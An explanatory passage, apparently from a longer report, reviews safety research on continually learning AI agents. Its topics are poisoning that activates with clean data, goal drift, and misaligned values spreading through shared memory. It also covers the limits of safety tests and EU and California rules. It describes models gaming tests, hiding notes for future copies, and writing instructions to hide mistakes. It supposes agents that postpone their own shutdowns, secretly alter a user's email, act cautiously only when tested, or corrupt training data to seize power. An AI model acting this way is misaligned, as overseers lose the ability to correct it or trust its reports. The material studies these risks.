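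The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. Training for just as long on the original lists alone did not produce the effect, and removing the names from every example eliminated it. The effect also extended beyond numbers and German. Training on obsolete bird names mixed with current ones led models to talk like people of the 19th century, but only to a user with a particular name. A small image classifier showed the same pattern.

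The effect was smaller with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a small Qwen model only on examples of a model gaming the tests for minor tasks, paired with an instruction that invited it to do so. Under that instruction, the trained model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions, up from 4.3% before training. The figure rose to 15.7% when they mixed in ordinary answers to similar tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the rate of misaligned answers stayed close to its original level, so a safety test that used only those instructions would have missed the change.

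The clean examples had the most effect when they closely resembled the poisoned ones. With general instruction data the figure was 9.7%, and with school mathematics problems it was 6.0%, no higher than without any clean data. But a company that trains a coding model on its users' work collects a lot of closely matching data without trying. Checking each batch separately might not protect the company, because a batch that has no effect on its own could become harmful when combined with clean data.

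Nobody has shown this in a deployed system. Clarke and colleagues used two small language models, with 8 billion and 4 billion weights, and constructed the poisoned data themselves. They mixed the poisoned and clean examples in a single training set and trained the models to imitate them. By contrast, Cursor's updates use reinforcement learning, and a model that learns continually receives its data in sequence. Clarke and colleagues did not test whether clean data that arrives weeks after the poison can still activate it.

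## Could a learning agent's goals change, and could the change spread?

An agent that has lost its refusals complies with more harmful requests, but an agent whose goals had changed might do harm that no user requested. The arguments that learning could change an agent's goals are fairly detailed. The evidence is thinner, and much of it comes from experiments in which researchers supplied the unwanted goal themselves.

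### Refusals, beliefs and goals

In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo defines values as what an agent treats as desirable in itself, goals as outcomes that realise those values, and strategies as ways of reaching goals. An agent usually drops a strategy that stops working. Ngo doubts that anyone can separate the categories sharply.

Herd gives the example of an office agent that comes to see AI agents as people. This new belief changes what the agent does, while its stated goal stays the same. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals.

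Suppose a company has an agent that maintains its computers. The agent's instructions tell it to avoid harming people and to shut down outdated AI assistants every Friday. While reading about AI for another job, it decides that such assistants are people and saves that conclusion, so on Friday it postpones the shutdowns. Nobody has edited its instructions, and it is still trying to avoid harming people, but it now counts more things as people.

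The table compares this with two other changes in the same agent.

| What changed | What the agent does | What would probably reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal | Wipes a colleague's computer when a user asks, which it used to refuse to do | Training or instructions that restore the refusal |
| A belief | Postpones the shutdowns because it counts the assistants as people | Deleting the note, or convincing the agent that it is wrong |
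| A goal | Keeps the assistants running even after it has stopped counting them as people | Changing what the agent pursues, since new facts would not be enough |

Testers could distinguish a changed belief from a changed goal by removing the belief and watching what the agent does next. Removing the belief is fairly easy if it is in a note, but much harder if it is in the weights. The immediate result may be the same whether the belief or the goal changed, because the assistants stay on.

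### Jobs that reward the wrong thing

A developer can choose a model's training tasks before release and remove those that teach bad habits, but after release a learning agent trains on whatever work its customers give it. Subramani, Arike and colleagues describe this in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* as an extra stage of training whose objective is to do well at the job. They compare it with the way jobs can change people. Those who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and those paid for engagement may start to care more about attracting attention than being accurate.

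For this to change an agent's goals, four things have to be true:

1. The job's measure of success differs from what the developer intended.
2. The agent's updates follow that measure.
3. What the agent learns carries over to situations where the measure no longer applies.
4. Nothing pulls the agent back.

Examples of the first two already exist. Cursor's model put off risky edits by asking questions, and the customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues tested gave unnecessary refunds because refunds had earned it high ratings. Neither case shows that the habit carried over to other work. The customer-service agent may have learned only that refunds are the right response in that job. Researchers could test whether it had come to pursue approval for its own sake by moving it to a job where nobody rates it.

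Emergent misalignment is the best evidence that bad habits learned in one task can spread to others. But the training examples that caused it were plainly bad, such as insecure code. A slightly flawed reward might have a much weaker effect, or one that builds up slowly.

Subramani and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that something will counteract changes in a learning agent's goals. Character training, which teaches a model stable values and dispositions, may become harder for later learning to override, and a developer could repeat it during deployment. They are more worried about agents whose updates can take them arbitrarily far from the tested version.

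### Holding a goal through a long job

The most direct measurements of goal drift come from a stock-trading simulation. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) told agents either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The agents then received emails and news stories that encouraged the other goal but contained no direct instruction to switch. The drift score measured how much this pressure reduced the share of money invested in stocks that matched the assigned goal. An agent that invested 80% of its budget in those stocks without the pressure and 60% with it scored 0.2.

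All four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, drifted to some extent. With plain instructions, average scores over 20 runs ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. More forceful instructions reduced drift considerably, and with them Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

In another version, agents had to pursue one goal temporarily as a step towards the other. The longer they did so, the worse they were at switching back. Arike and colleagues found evidence that this happened because models become more likely to continue the pattern of their earlier actions as the context window fills up. This is a simpler explanation than the agents coming to value the temporary goal for its own sake, which is a common worry about advanced AI. For example, a system that makes money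 for some purpose might come to treat making money as the purpose.

Newer models drift much less under the same pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then gave these models the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, and had them continue its work for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning generally drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually recognised the correct goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

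A learning agent faces a similar situation whenever it begins a job by reading records of earlier ones, but none of these agents stored anything for later jobs or changed its weights. Every model in the takeover test continued the same recorded run, with only ten repetitions. Part of what looked like drift also came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when its instructions stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

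Menon and colleagues ran a similar test in a simulated emergency department, with five repetitions. The agents were told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while deaths and messages from the administration pushed them to treat the most severe cases first. After taking over from a weaker agent under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Drifting here meant giving priority to the sickest patients, so a high drift score shows that an agent departed from its instructions, but not that it became more dangerous.

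The model's own values can also contribute to drift. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested programming agents whose instructions included a constraint on how to work. The agents drifted much more readily in one direction than in the other. The study identifies the model's values, outside pressure and the amount of accumulated context as likely factors. If values matter in this way, character training could keep an agent's goals stable in some jobs and pull it away from its instructions in others.

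### Reflection that ends in a simpler principle

An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. In what Ngo calls "value systematization", an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. His main example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which explains many of those intuitions and overrides some of the others.

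Suppose an assistant values following users' instructions, telling them the truth and protecting them from harm. These values sometimes conflict, and after many conflicts the assistant saves a rule to do whatever benefits the user most in the long run. The rule nearly always gives the same answer as the old values, because people usually benefit from getting what they ask for. Then a user dictates an angry email and tells the assistant to send it word for word. The assistant softens the email without telling her. It used to value following instructions for its own sake, but now it follows them only when doing so seems to benefit the user.

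In one of Ngo's examples, an AI that values obedience and human morality might combine them into the goal of doing what people would want under ideal conditions. In another, an AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might combine them into the goal of gaining power over the world. Ngo thinks it would be hard to predict which kind of change will happen, or to detect the change when it does.

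The original essay is mostly about training, but Subramani and colleagues apply the idea to agents that learn during deployment. For the idea to apply, an agent has to reflect on what to pursue, arrive at a principle that its developer did not intend, save it, and act on it later. Lasting memory makes it possible to save the principle.

Whether agents will reflect on their goals at all is disputed. An agent could think hard about methods and leave its goals alone, and a developer might train it to do exactly that. Subramani and colleagues reply that good planning includes asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, so a capable agent will have some practice at questioning goals. They accept that it is less obvious whether this would extend to the agent's most basic aims, but they describe several things that could lead it there:

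- Its values conflict, as in the email example.
- It has to act in an unfamiliar situation where people's preferences are unclear.
- It changes its view of what exists. An agent that values conscious welfare might conclude that consciousness, as people usually understand it, is not real, and then have to decide what to value instead.
- Its developer encourages reflection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out the values the company wants the model to have, expresses the hope that Claude will examine those values and come to endorse them.

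People often handle conflicts between their values by following whichever value seems stronger at the time, rather than by adopting a simpler principle. *Value systematization* points out that people do much more to systematise their morals than their taste in food. Ngo suspects that AI systems may systematise their values less than people do, partly because large networks have less need to simplify. He also describes the opposite process, in which an AI that values resources in general, but trains only where money is available, might end up valuing only money.

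One respondent to the survey by Subramani, Arike and colleagues pointed out that an agent with a single overriding goal would also have little to reconcile. This reply is less convincing for today's commercial assistants, because developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless at the same time. Character training is a better answer for these assistants, since an agent with firmly established values may decide on reflection to keep them.

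Eight of nine survey respondents expected continually learning agents to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this reflection to cause significant goal drift in early transformative systems. With a group that small, one different answer would have made this the majority view. The two results are consistent if reflection often leaves goals mostly unchanged.

There is hardly any direct evidence about this pathway. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd proposed giving an agent an existing memory system, placing it in a text-based virtual world and observing how its beliefs changed. The stock-trading experiments instead tested whether agents would keep a goal under outside pressure.

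### Which goals would spread?

Learning agents will probably share some of what they learn, because it would be wasteful for each to learn everything separately. Several coding agents working on one project may already read the same instruction file. If one agent acquired an unwanted goal, that goal could spread to other agents the same way a useful lesson would.

Alex Mallen argues that some goals would spread this way more than others. The argument appears in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* and can be set out as follows:

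1. A model behaves differently in different contexts, so a few of its many running copies may show unusual values.
2. A copy that values long-term influence has a reason to make later copies share its values.
3. A copy that cares only about its present job has no such reason.
4. Values aimed at long-term influence are therefore particularly likely to spread through shared memory, even if they are rare at first.
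5. Many values of this kind are dangerous.

Mallen gives the example of an AI that sometimes objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does nothing important about this, but occasionally it leaves a note encouraging later copies to improve AI welfare, hidden because it expects the company to object to the cost. Over time, this concern might become strong enough to motivate the AI to take power from the company, for instance by secretly corrupting the training data for future models. Mallen acknowledges that the AI's motives might be justifiable.

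Whether a changed goal spreads depends on how agents share what they learn. If every copy loads the same notes, a single entry can reach all of them, though deleting that entry may be enough to stop the spread. Values could also spread through shared weights if the company trains the model on records of the model's conversations. Reinforcement learning based on human feedback would be a less reliable channel, because people decide which behaviour to reward. Mallen notes that an agent would already have to be manipulating its training to send a message this way.

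Subramani and colleagues point out that an agent that stores everything it learns in text files could copy those files and use them to start another agent, without stealing any model weights. They still worry more about goals spreading through shared memories that people cannot read.

Mallen called the risk speculative and knew of no clear examples. Another objection is that ideas can spread between agents without lasting learning, since one agent can send another a message. In that case, learning adds to an existing problem by letting the ideas persist.

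### Personas that users copied

People can carry ideas between chatbots too. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and found users whose chatbots had taken on similar personas. These personas wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness. Most cases began with ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Some users shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out such a persona in somebody else's chatbot. Others shared "spores", which describe a particular persona in enough detail to recreate it in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked.

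People did the copying in these cases. Memory may have helped, and some users credited the feature that lets ChatGPT remember past chats. But the number of cases surged at the start of April 2025, before OpenAI released that feature on 10 April. Lopez considers a 27 March update to the model a more likely cause.

These cases show that a persona can persist and spread even though the model's weights do not change. Because Lopez searched public posts, the cases cannot show how common this is. They also don't establish that any model had the goal of spreading itself. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggests that users may have spread the personas out of misguided altruism, believing they were helping fellow sentient beings. A follow-up essay, *Persona Parasitology*, observes that people had mostly used the comparison with parasites as a description, and asks what it would predict.

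### Experiments on spread between agents

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ideas could spread without people carrying them. Six agents worked on a shared coding project. The researchers instructed one of them to promote a cause and allowed it only to send messages. The causes were whale welfare, AI welfare, the dominance of one country, and the dominance of AI over people. They counted an agent as converted if, at the end, its memory file clearly advocated the cause.

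In one run, agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted whale welfare as a cause and began writing software to translate whale calls. Harmful causes generally spread less well. Agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash adopted the cause of AI dominance, but those built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. Causes also spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to pass the idea on.

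A second experiment used a chain of agents that met in pairs. Their files followed the design of OpenClaw, and the researchers cleared each agent's context window between sessions, so an idea could survive only if an agent wrote it down. If each agent that hears an idea adopts it with probability p, and each adopter talks to n new agents, the idea tends to spread when

n × p > 1.

With p at 20%, for example, each adopter would have to reach more than five others.

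Some ideas spread at a steady rate over ten steps while their content changed. A message about American dominance turned into a concern about the agents' computer infrastructure. A message about AI supremacy mixed with the helpful personality in the agents' default files, and later agents described themselves as resourceful and waited for people to give them goals. This partly supports Mallen's argument, because the parts that survived were those that led agents to pass the message on. But the dangerous content often faded, which does not follow from Mallen's argument. Some messages kept more of their content because they included an instruction to copy them exactly.

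Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model rewrite the messages repeatedly and kept the versions that spread best. Their results therefore show that messages that spread this well can exist, but not how often they would arise in ordinary work. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all the spread, and the researchers describe the present risk as real but limited.

A change can also spread in ways less obvious than open persuasion. In *Thought Virus*, researchers biased one agent using text that seemed unrelated to the bias. The bias then spread through a network of six agents, weakening but not disappearing.

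### Passing a goal to a successor

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of Mallen's argument in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*. They gave one agent an unwanted goal and a job in which it could write to memory but not act on that goal. A second agent then read the memory. It had ordinary instructions and a different job, in which the unwanted action was possible. In one of the 20 scenarios, which resembles the email example above, an assistant rewrites a message that its user wanted sent exactly as dictated.

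The researchers ran each scenario eight times per model. The table gives averages for the ten models that they could test on every scenario.

| What the first agent's instructions contained | Runs in which the second agent carried out the unwanted goal |
|---|---|
| The goal itself, sometimes with a suggestion to pass it on | 58% |
| Only values that might lead to the goal | 18% |
| Neither | 0% |

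The 18% is the most relevant figure for Mallen's argument, because those instructions included no request to pursue the goal or save it for a successor. But an automated search had selected instructions that produced this behaviour in each model, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents with such values would leave notes. Das and colleagues also did not test whether values aimed at long-term influence spread more easily than other values.

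It is also unclear whether the second agent's goals had changed. It found what looked like an instruction from an earlier session and followed it. It may simply have been mistaken about what it was supposed to do, and deleting the note might have corrected the mistake.

Notes can last a long time if nobody deletes them. The researchers inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents in ten combinations of model and scenario. In several, the extra sessions barely changed how likely the last agent was to act on the note. In the three most harmful scenarios tested this way, the note's effect faded. In one of these, an agent recognised the note as malicious and warned later agents in the shared memory not to follow it, so a shared memory can spread corrections as well as unwanted goals.

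Das and colleagues also list related behaviour that developers and government testers have reported. An early version of a Claude model left hidden notes for future copies of itself. OpenAI's models wrote unauthorised instructions into the summaries they make when their context window fills up, including instructions to hide mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute described unwanted goals that persisted through such summaries during a cybersecurity test. Models can evidently try to influence how they or their copies behave later, as Mallen's argument requires. But these summaries carry a message only from one part of a job to the next, whereas Mallen predicts that an initially rare value will become more common over many jobs.

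## What do safety tests and rules still cover once an agent keeps learning?

Developers usually test a finished model for bad goals and weak refusals, then release that same version. Safety training comes near the end of development, so little training follows that could undo it. Subramani, Arike and colleagues call this a last-mover advantage. Continual learning removes this advantage because the agent's own updates come after safety training.

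The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, which passes its safety tests by refusing to write malware. After release, users object to some of its refusals, often for good reasons, such as needing to test their own company's security. If the updates favour responses that satisfy users, CodeBot learns that people who object are usually honest, and it refuses less often. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and answer them more cautiously. CodeBot would then pass the original tests again even though it had become less safe in ordinary use.

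### What a thousand successful trials show

Suppose testers give an agent 1,000 independent tasks that are representative of its real work, and it completes all of them without a harmful failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰,

which drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only for the version they tested.

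An agent that updates every five hours, as Cursor's model does, goes through 144 versions in 30 days. Giving each version the full test of 1,000 trials would take 144,000 trials. If the testers divided 1,000 trials among all the versions, each would get about seven, and seven successes show only that a version's failure rate is below about 35%. A version that failed one time in five would pass all seven trials 21% of the time.

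Successive versions of an agent resemble each other, so old test results remain some evidence about new versions. That evidence is weaker when behaviour can change suddenly. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, safety declined gradually under self-training but collapsed suddenly in the customer-service agent.

The number of versions grows much faster if each agent learns separately. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 21.6 million versions in 30 days. Chan points out that current safety tests assume a static model, take place before release and cost too much to repeat continually. A model might also adapt to tests it was given repeatedly, especially if it learned from the results.

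Chan suggests two checks that might still work. The first is to run classifiers that take little compute while people use the model, including "probes" that use the model's internal activity instead of its text. The second is to test whether behaviour stays consistent when it should. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws have changed since its training. Neither check had been tried on continual learning when Chan gave the talk, and Chan expected they would not be enough.

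Even when a model's weights are fixed, changes to the material an agent stores, such as its notes, can alter its behaviour after the model has passed a safety test (*Context Scaling*, 2026). A test report that identifies only the model therefore does not identify the agent people are using.

*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning Should Be Continual* (2026) argues that a fixed system becomes less safe as the world changes, unless people intervene, and that learning could help a system adapt to new safety rules. This is a good reason to update systems, but it doesn't show that a system can safely update itself without new tests. A company can also test and release a successor as the world changes.

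### Can an agent learn what its developer filtered out?

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the pre-training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their filter flagged documents by searching for technical terms, and in one version a small language model then checked some of the flagged documents. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what remained.

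The filtered models had little knowledge of the forbidden topics and did as well as ordinary models on unrelated subjects. Restoring that knowledge was very difficult, even with 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Anthropic has also reported that filtering reduced a model's harmful knowledge without otherwise making it less capable.

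In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made relearning even harder by regularly adjusting the weights during pre-training on filtered data to make the model worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model, a billion-weight model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

These experiments concern people deliberately retraining a downloaded model, but they also suggest how much an agent would have to read during its work to recover the knowledge. An agent that trained on a million tokens a day about one subject would take 300 days to reach 300 million. A thousand agents with shared weights would take about seven hours. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens is not very much and expect finding good material to be harder for attackers, but an agent at a biology company might come across such material every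 day.

One reply is that web search has already weakened these filters. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on 1,000 questions about research papers, giving them the abstract that contained each answer. The filtered models did well, so they could use knowledge they had never learned. Learning during deployment therefore makes less difference than it would if agents had no outside information.

It could still make a large difference to expertise. Finding an answer in an abstract is much easier than combining hundreds of papers into a working method, and Byrnes doubts that a model with fixed weights can do this when the underlying concepts are new to it. If he is right, updates to the weights would threaten filtering much more than notes would. O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard could stop a model from using the abstracts by disrupting its internal processing of harmful text.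 But no combination of defences they tested withstood both retraining and access to the abstracts, and an agent that updates its weights and searches the web could have both.

Filtering can affect a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between an action their developers would want and a tempting alternative, such as avoiding shutdown. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the unwanted action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI reduced this to 31%, and adding stories and articles about AI systems behaving well reduced it to 9%. After all the models had received the same post-training and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the added text still chose the unwanted action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

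The evidence for a lasting benefit is clearer for adding good examples than for filtering out bad ones. Tice and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and fairly small models, and they did not test whether the effect survives months of learning on the job. But their results suggest that pre-training data can give a learning agent a better starting point, even if filtering can no longer keep the agent ignorant of what was removed.

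### Testing how an agent changes

Nobody can fully test every version of a system that keeps learning, so Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) propose testing how the system changes with experience in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. They distinguish three levels of learning: in-context, which ends with the session; storage-based, which uses notes and skills; and parameter-based, which changes the weights or the arrangement of the system's parts. They include in-context learning even though it leaves no lasting change, and researchers can use it to practise these tests on existing systems.

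Pacchiardi and colleagues write z for everything that a system carries forward from its past, including its memories and weights. Its possible answers y to a question x then have the probabilities

p(y | z, x).

A learning system's z changes with experience, while a frozen system's stays fixed. Testers cannot usefully examine every number in z, so they would estimate a "behavioural profile" of what the system can do and what it tends to do. A trajectory is the path this profile takes over time.

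The first part of the proposal is a sandbox in which many copies of a system learn from long experience before release. Testers could write the tasks in advance, use simulated users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they would switch off learning, measure each copy's profile, and let it resume learning. Switching off learning during measurement reduces the problem Chan describes, in which a model adapts to its tests.

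Suppose testers put 1,000 copies of an office agent through six simulated months of work, and ten start making payments without permission. The testers could then estimate how often the problem occurs. If all ten copies had earlier received praise for paying a bill quickly, the testers would also have a good idea of its cause. They couldn't have learned either of these things by testing the agent only on its first day.

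The second part is a monitor that forecasts how a deployed system will change. Developers would train it on the sandbox records, which show each copy's state, what happened to it and how it behaved later. The monitor would estimate how a real agent's next experiences are likely to affect it, give the uncertainty of that forecast, and warn the company early enough to intervene. Pacchiardi and colleagues point to work by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates within one session, though forecasting changes over months of work would be much harder.

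This approach makes the statistics useful again because each trial is a whole history. If 1,000 representative histories all end safely, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of real ones will go wrong. But for a product with ten million separate agents, that could still mean 30,000 dangerous agents. Representative histories are also hard to create. Alex Mallen has noted that invented memories are unlikely to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work.

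Pacchiardi and colleagues name two obstacles that might defeat the approach even with realistic histories. The first is sensitivity to small differences, which also limits weather forecasts. In a chaotic system, a small initial difference δ₀ grows roughly as

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt),

where t is time and λ measures how fast nearby paths separate. Suppose the difference between two agents doubles every ten jobs. A difference of 0.1% would grow about a thousandfold in 100 jobs, so the agents would no longer resemble each other. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 33 jobs.

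The second obstacle is that a system may have several possible end states. A customer-service agent, for example, might settle into following the refund policy or into ignoring it. Sandbox runs that all end well may not have included the events that lead to the bad state. If those events occur in 1% of histories, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will include none of them. An attacker who knew about these events could cause them.

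A single example can prove that either obstacle exists, but no number of successful runs can completely rule it out. Pacchiardi and colleagues present arguments rather than experiments, and how much either obstacle affects real agents is an open question. They want researchers to find out by testing current systems, and developers to prefer learning methods whose results are easier to predict.

Existing output filters will still catch some plainly harmful text, but developers set them up using the version of the agent they released. If the agent keeps learning, the filters may miss new kinds of harmful behaviour, or keep blocking requests that the agent has since learned to handle safely.

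### Scoring changes to skill files

Inspecting each change to an agent's files as it happens is easier. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) presents a method for estimating whether an edit to a skill file makes the agent more or less likely to seek sensitive data, such as passwords. The paper appeared at a workshop of ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

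The method first converts the old and new files into lists of numbers, B and A, each scaled to the same length. It then calculates the direction of the change:

d = (A − B) / |A − B|.

From edits that people have already labelled, it learns a direction w that corresponds to seeking more sensitive data. The score for a new edit is

d · w + b,

where b is a constant. A positive score means that the edit probably makes the agent seek more sensitive data, and a negative score means less.

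The researchers started with 63 public skill files and wrote edits that made each one clearly better or worse in this respect. Five files received one edit of each kind, for a total of 68 edits. They predicted whether each edit was better or worse using a model fitted to the other 67, and got 62 right, or 91.2%. The six mistakes mostly involved smaller changes. Rules that flagged suspicious words got only 63.2% right, partly because they didn't always distinguish instructions to collect passwords from instructions to protect them.

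GPT-5.4 got all 68 right when asked about each edit. The scoring method is faster and always gives the same result for the same files, so a company could use it to screen every edit and send high-scoring ones to a stronger model. Leshin and colleagues also ran the scoring method on an engineering assistant. The highest score went to an edit that let the assistant connect to other computers and set up virtual machines, which was a sensible edit to flag.

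Every edit in the test was meant to change the trait, so the 91.2% does not show how well the method would work as an alarm. Most real edits have nothing to do with sensitive data, and a company would need to know how often they set off false alarms. Testing single edits can also miss some harms. Zhao and colleagues found that agents became less safe as they retrieved more memories, even though each memory was harmless. If an agent learns through its weights and leaves its files unchanged, the method has nothing to compare.

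### When does a changed agent count as a new one?

Rules for AI also have to specify how large a change must be to require new checks. The table gives the most natural reading of three sets of rules.

| Rules | New notes or memories | New scaffold | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Not if the provider planned for them and had them assessed | Yes, if the change may affect compliance and was not part of the plan | Not if the provider planned the updates and had them assessed |
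| EU rules for general-purpose models | Probably not | Not by itself, though a new high-risk use brings extra duties | Only after heavy retraining, if another company does it |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | Probably not | Only if the modification is substantial |

The EU's AI Act allows for systems that learn. Its definition of an AI system, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The strictest duties to reassess a changed system apply to "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or advising doctors. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a change that may affect a high-risk system's compliance, such as a change of software architecture, makes it a new system that needs its own assessment. But changes that result from learning do not require a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance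 and the original assessment covered them.

Article 43(4) contains the binding version of this rule. myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces the wording from before this year's amendments, under which the provider must also describe the planned changes in the system's technical documentation. A provider could easily describe a nightly update that uses a fixed procedure and has to pass set tests, but a statement that an agent will learn whatever its job requires would give an assessor almost nothing to check.

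*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), shows how hard the boundary can be to draw. In one example, a shop uses AI to rank job applicants and regularly retrains it on the past year's applications. The procedure stays the same, but the system may gradually treat some groups differently. In another version, staff change the scoring criteria through an ordinary settings page, which alters the risks without changing any code or training data. An agent's notes could alter the risks in the same way.

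An approved change to one system can also cause problems in others. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and passes the result to systems that advise on anaesthetics and monitor recovery. A planned update might make the risk estimates more accurate but also unlike the ones the other systems were tested with, so those systems could perform worse even though nobody changed them. Agents that share memories could affect one another in a similar way.

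These high-risk rules do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the law that delayed them took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into other products.

The rules fit general-purpose assistants less well. CERRE points out that these assistants normally have no initial assessment of an intended purpose, so there is no approved baseline to compare a changed version with. A company that turns one into a tool for filtering job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear what happens if an office agent starts filtering applicants on its own, because the rule is written for cases where someone chose the new purpose. Continued learning could make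 such cases more common.

Changes to the underlying model fall under separate rules. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model counts as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Small updates would take a very long time to reach that threshold, and notes need no training compute.

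California's SB 53, like parts of the EU Act, uses training compute as a rough measure of which models are powerful enough to regulate (Wilf-Townsend, 2025, *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*). The measure becomes less reliable if a model gains important abilities after release. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report when they release a substantially modified version of a frontier model. That wording suits occasional releases better than a long series of small updates, none of which is substantial by itself.

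Continued learning also makes it harder to assign legal responsibility. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that trains a model not to discriminate, a software company that adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent whose everyday use gradually teaches the model to discriminate. The insurance agent caused the change but may have had no way to notice the change. The developer knows far more about such risks but no longer controls what the model learns.

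Companies' own safety frameworks have a similar weakness. In *Position: Comprehensive AI Governance Requires Addressing Non-Model Capability Gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) find that these frameworks concentrate on assessing and reducing risks before a model's release. Several of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which has such a framework. They argue that better scaffolds, more computing power during use and access to special data can make a system more capable without changing its model. A framework that requires new tests only for a new model would miss these gains and anything an agent learned through notes. It would require a test after a weight update only if the company counted the result as a new model.

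Goemans and colleagues recommend watching for new techniques after a model's release and reassessing older models when a new technique appears. They accept that the underlying model still limits what a scaffold can achieve, so testing models remains worthwhile. A company can also test every weight update, as Cursor does, though Cursor's tests before each release are much smaller than a full safety evaluation.

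### The European inquiries

The first major test of the EU's rules for agents concerns the security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. The Commission later sent each company two requests for information and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their risk assessments.

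Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

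The main legal difficulty is that the incidents happened during internal tests. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. But KultureGeek notes that Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. The Commission may therefore treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment.

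The inquiries do not depend on whether the agents were continual learners, but their outcome could matter a great deal for agents that are, because a company might use such agents internally for months before releasing anything. If the exemption covers internal use, the EU's rules might not apply until the agents have already done much of their learning.

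## How could learning agents be made safer?

If EU law exempts agents that a company uses only internally, their safety during that time will depend mostly on how the company designs their learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes designs by three properties:

- whether updates are bounded, so that the agent cannot end up arbitrarily far from the version that testers examined;
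- whether people can read what the agent has learned;
- whether updates stay with one agent or reach many.

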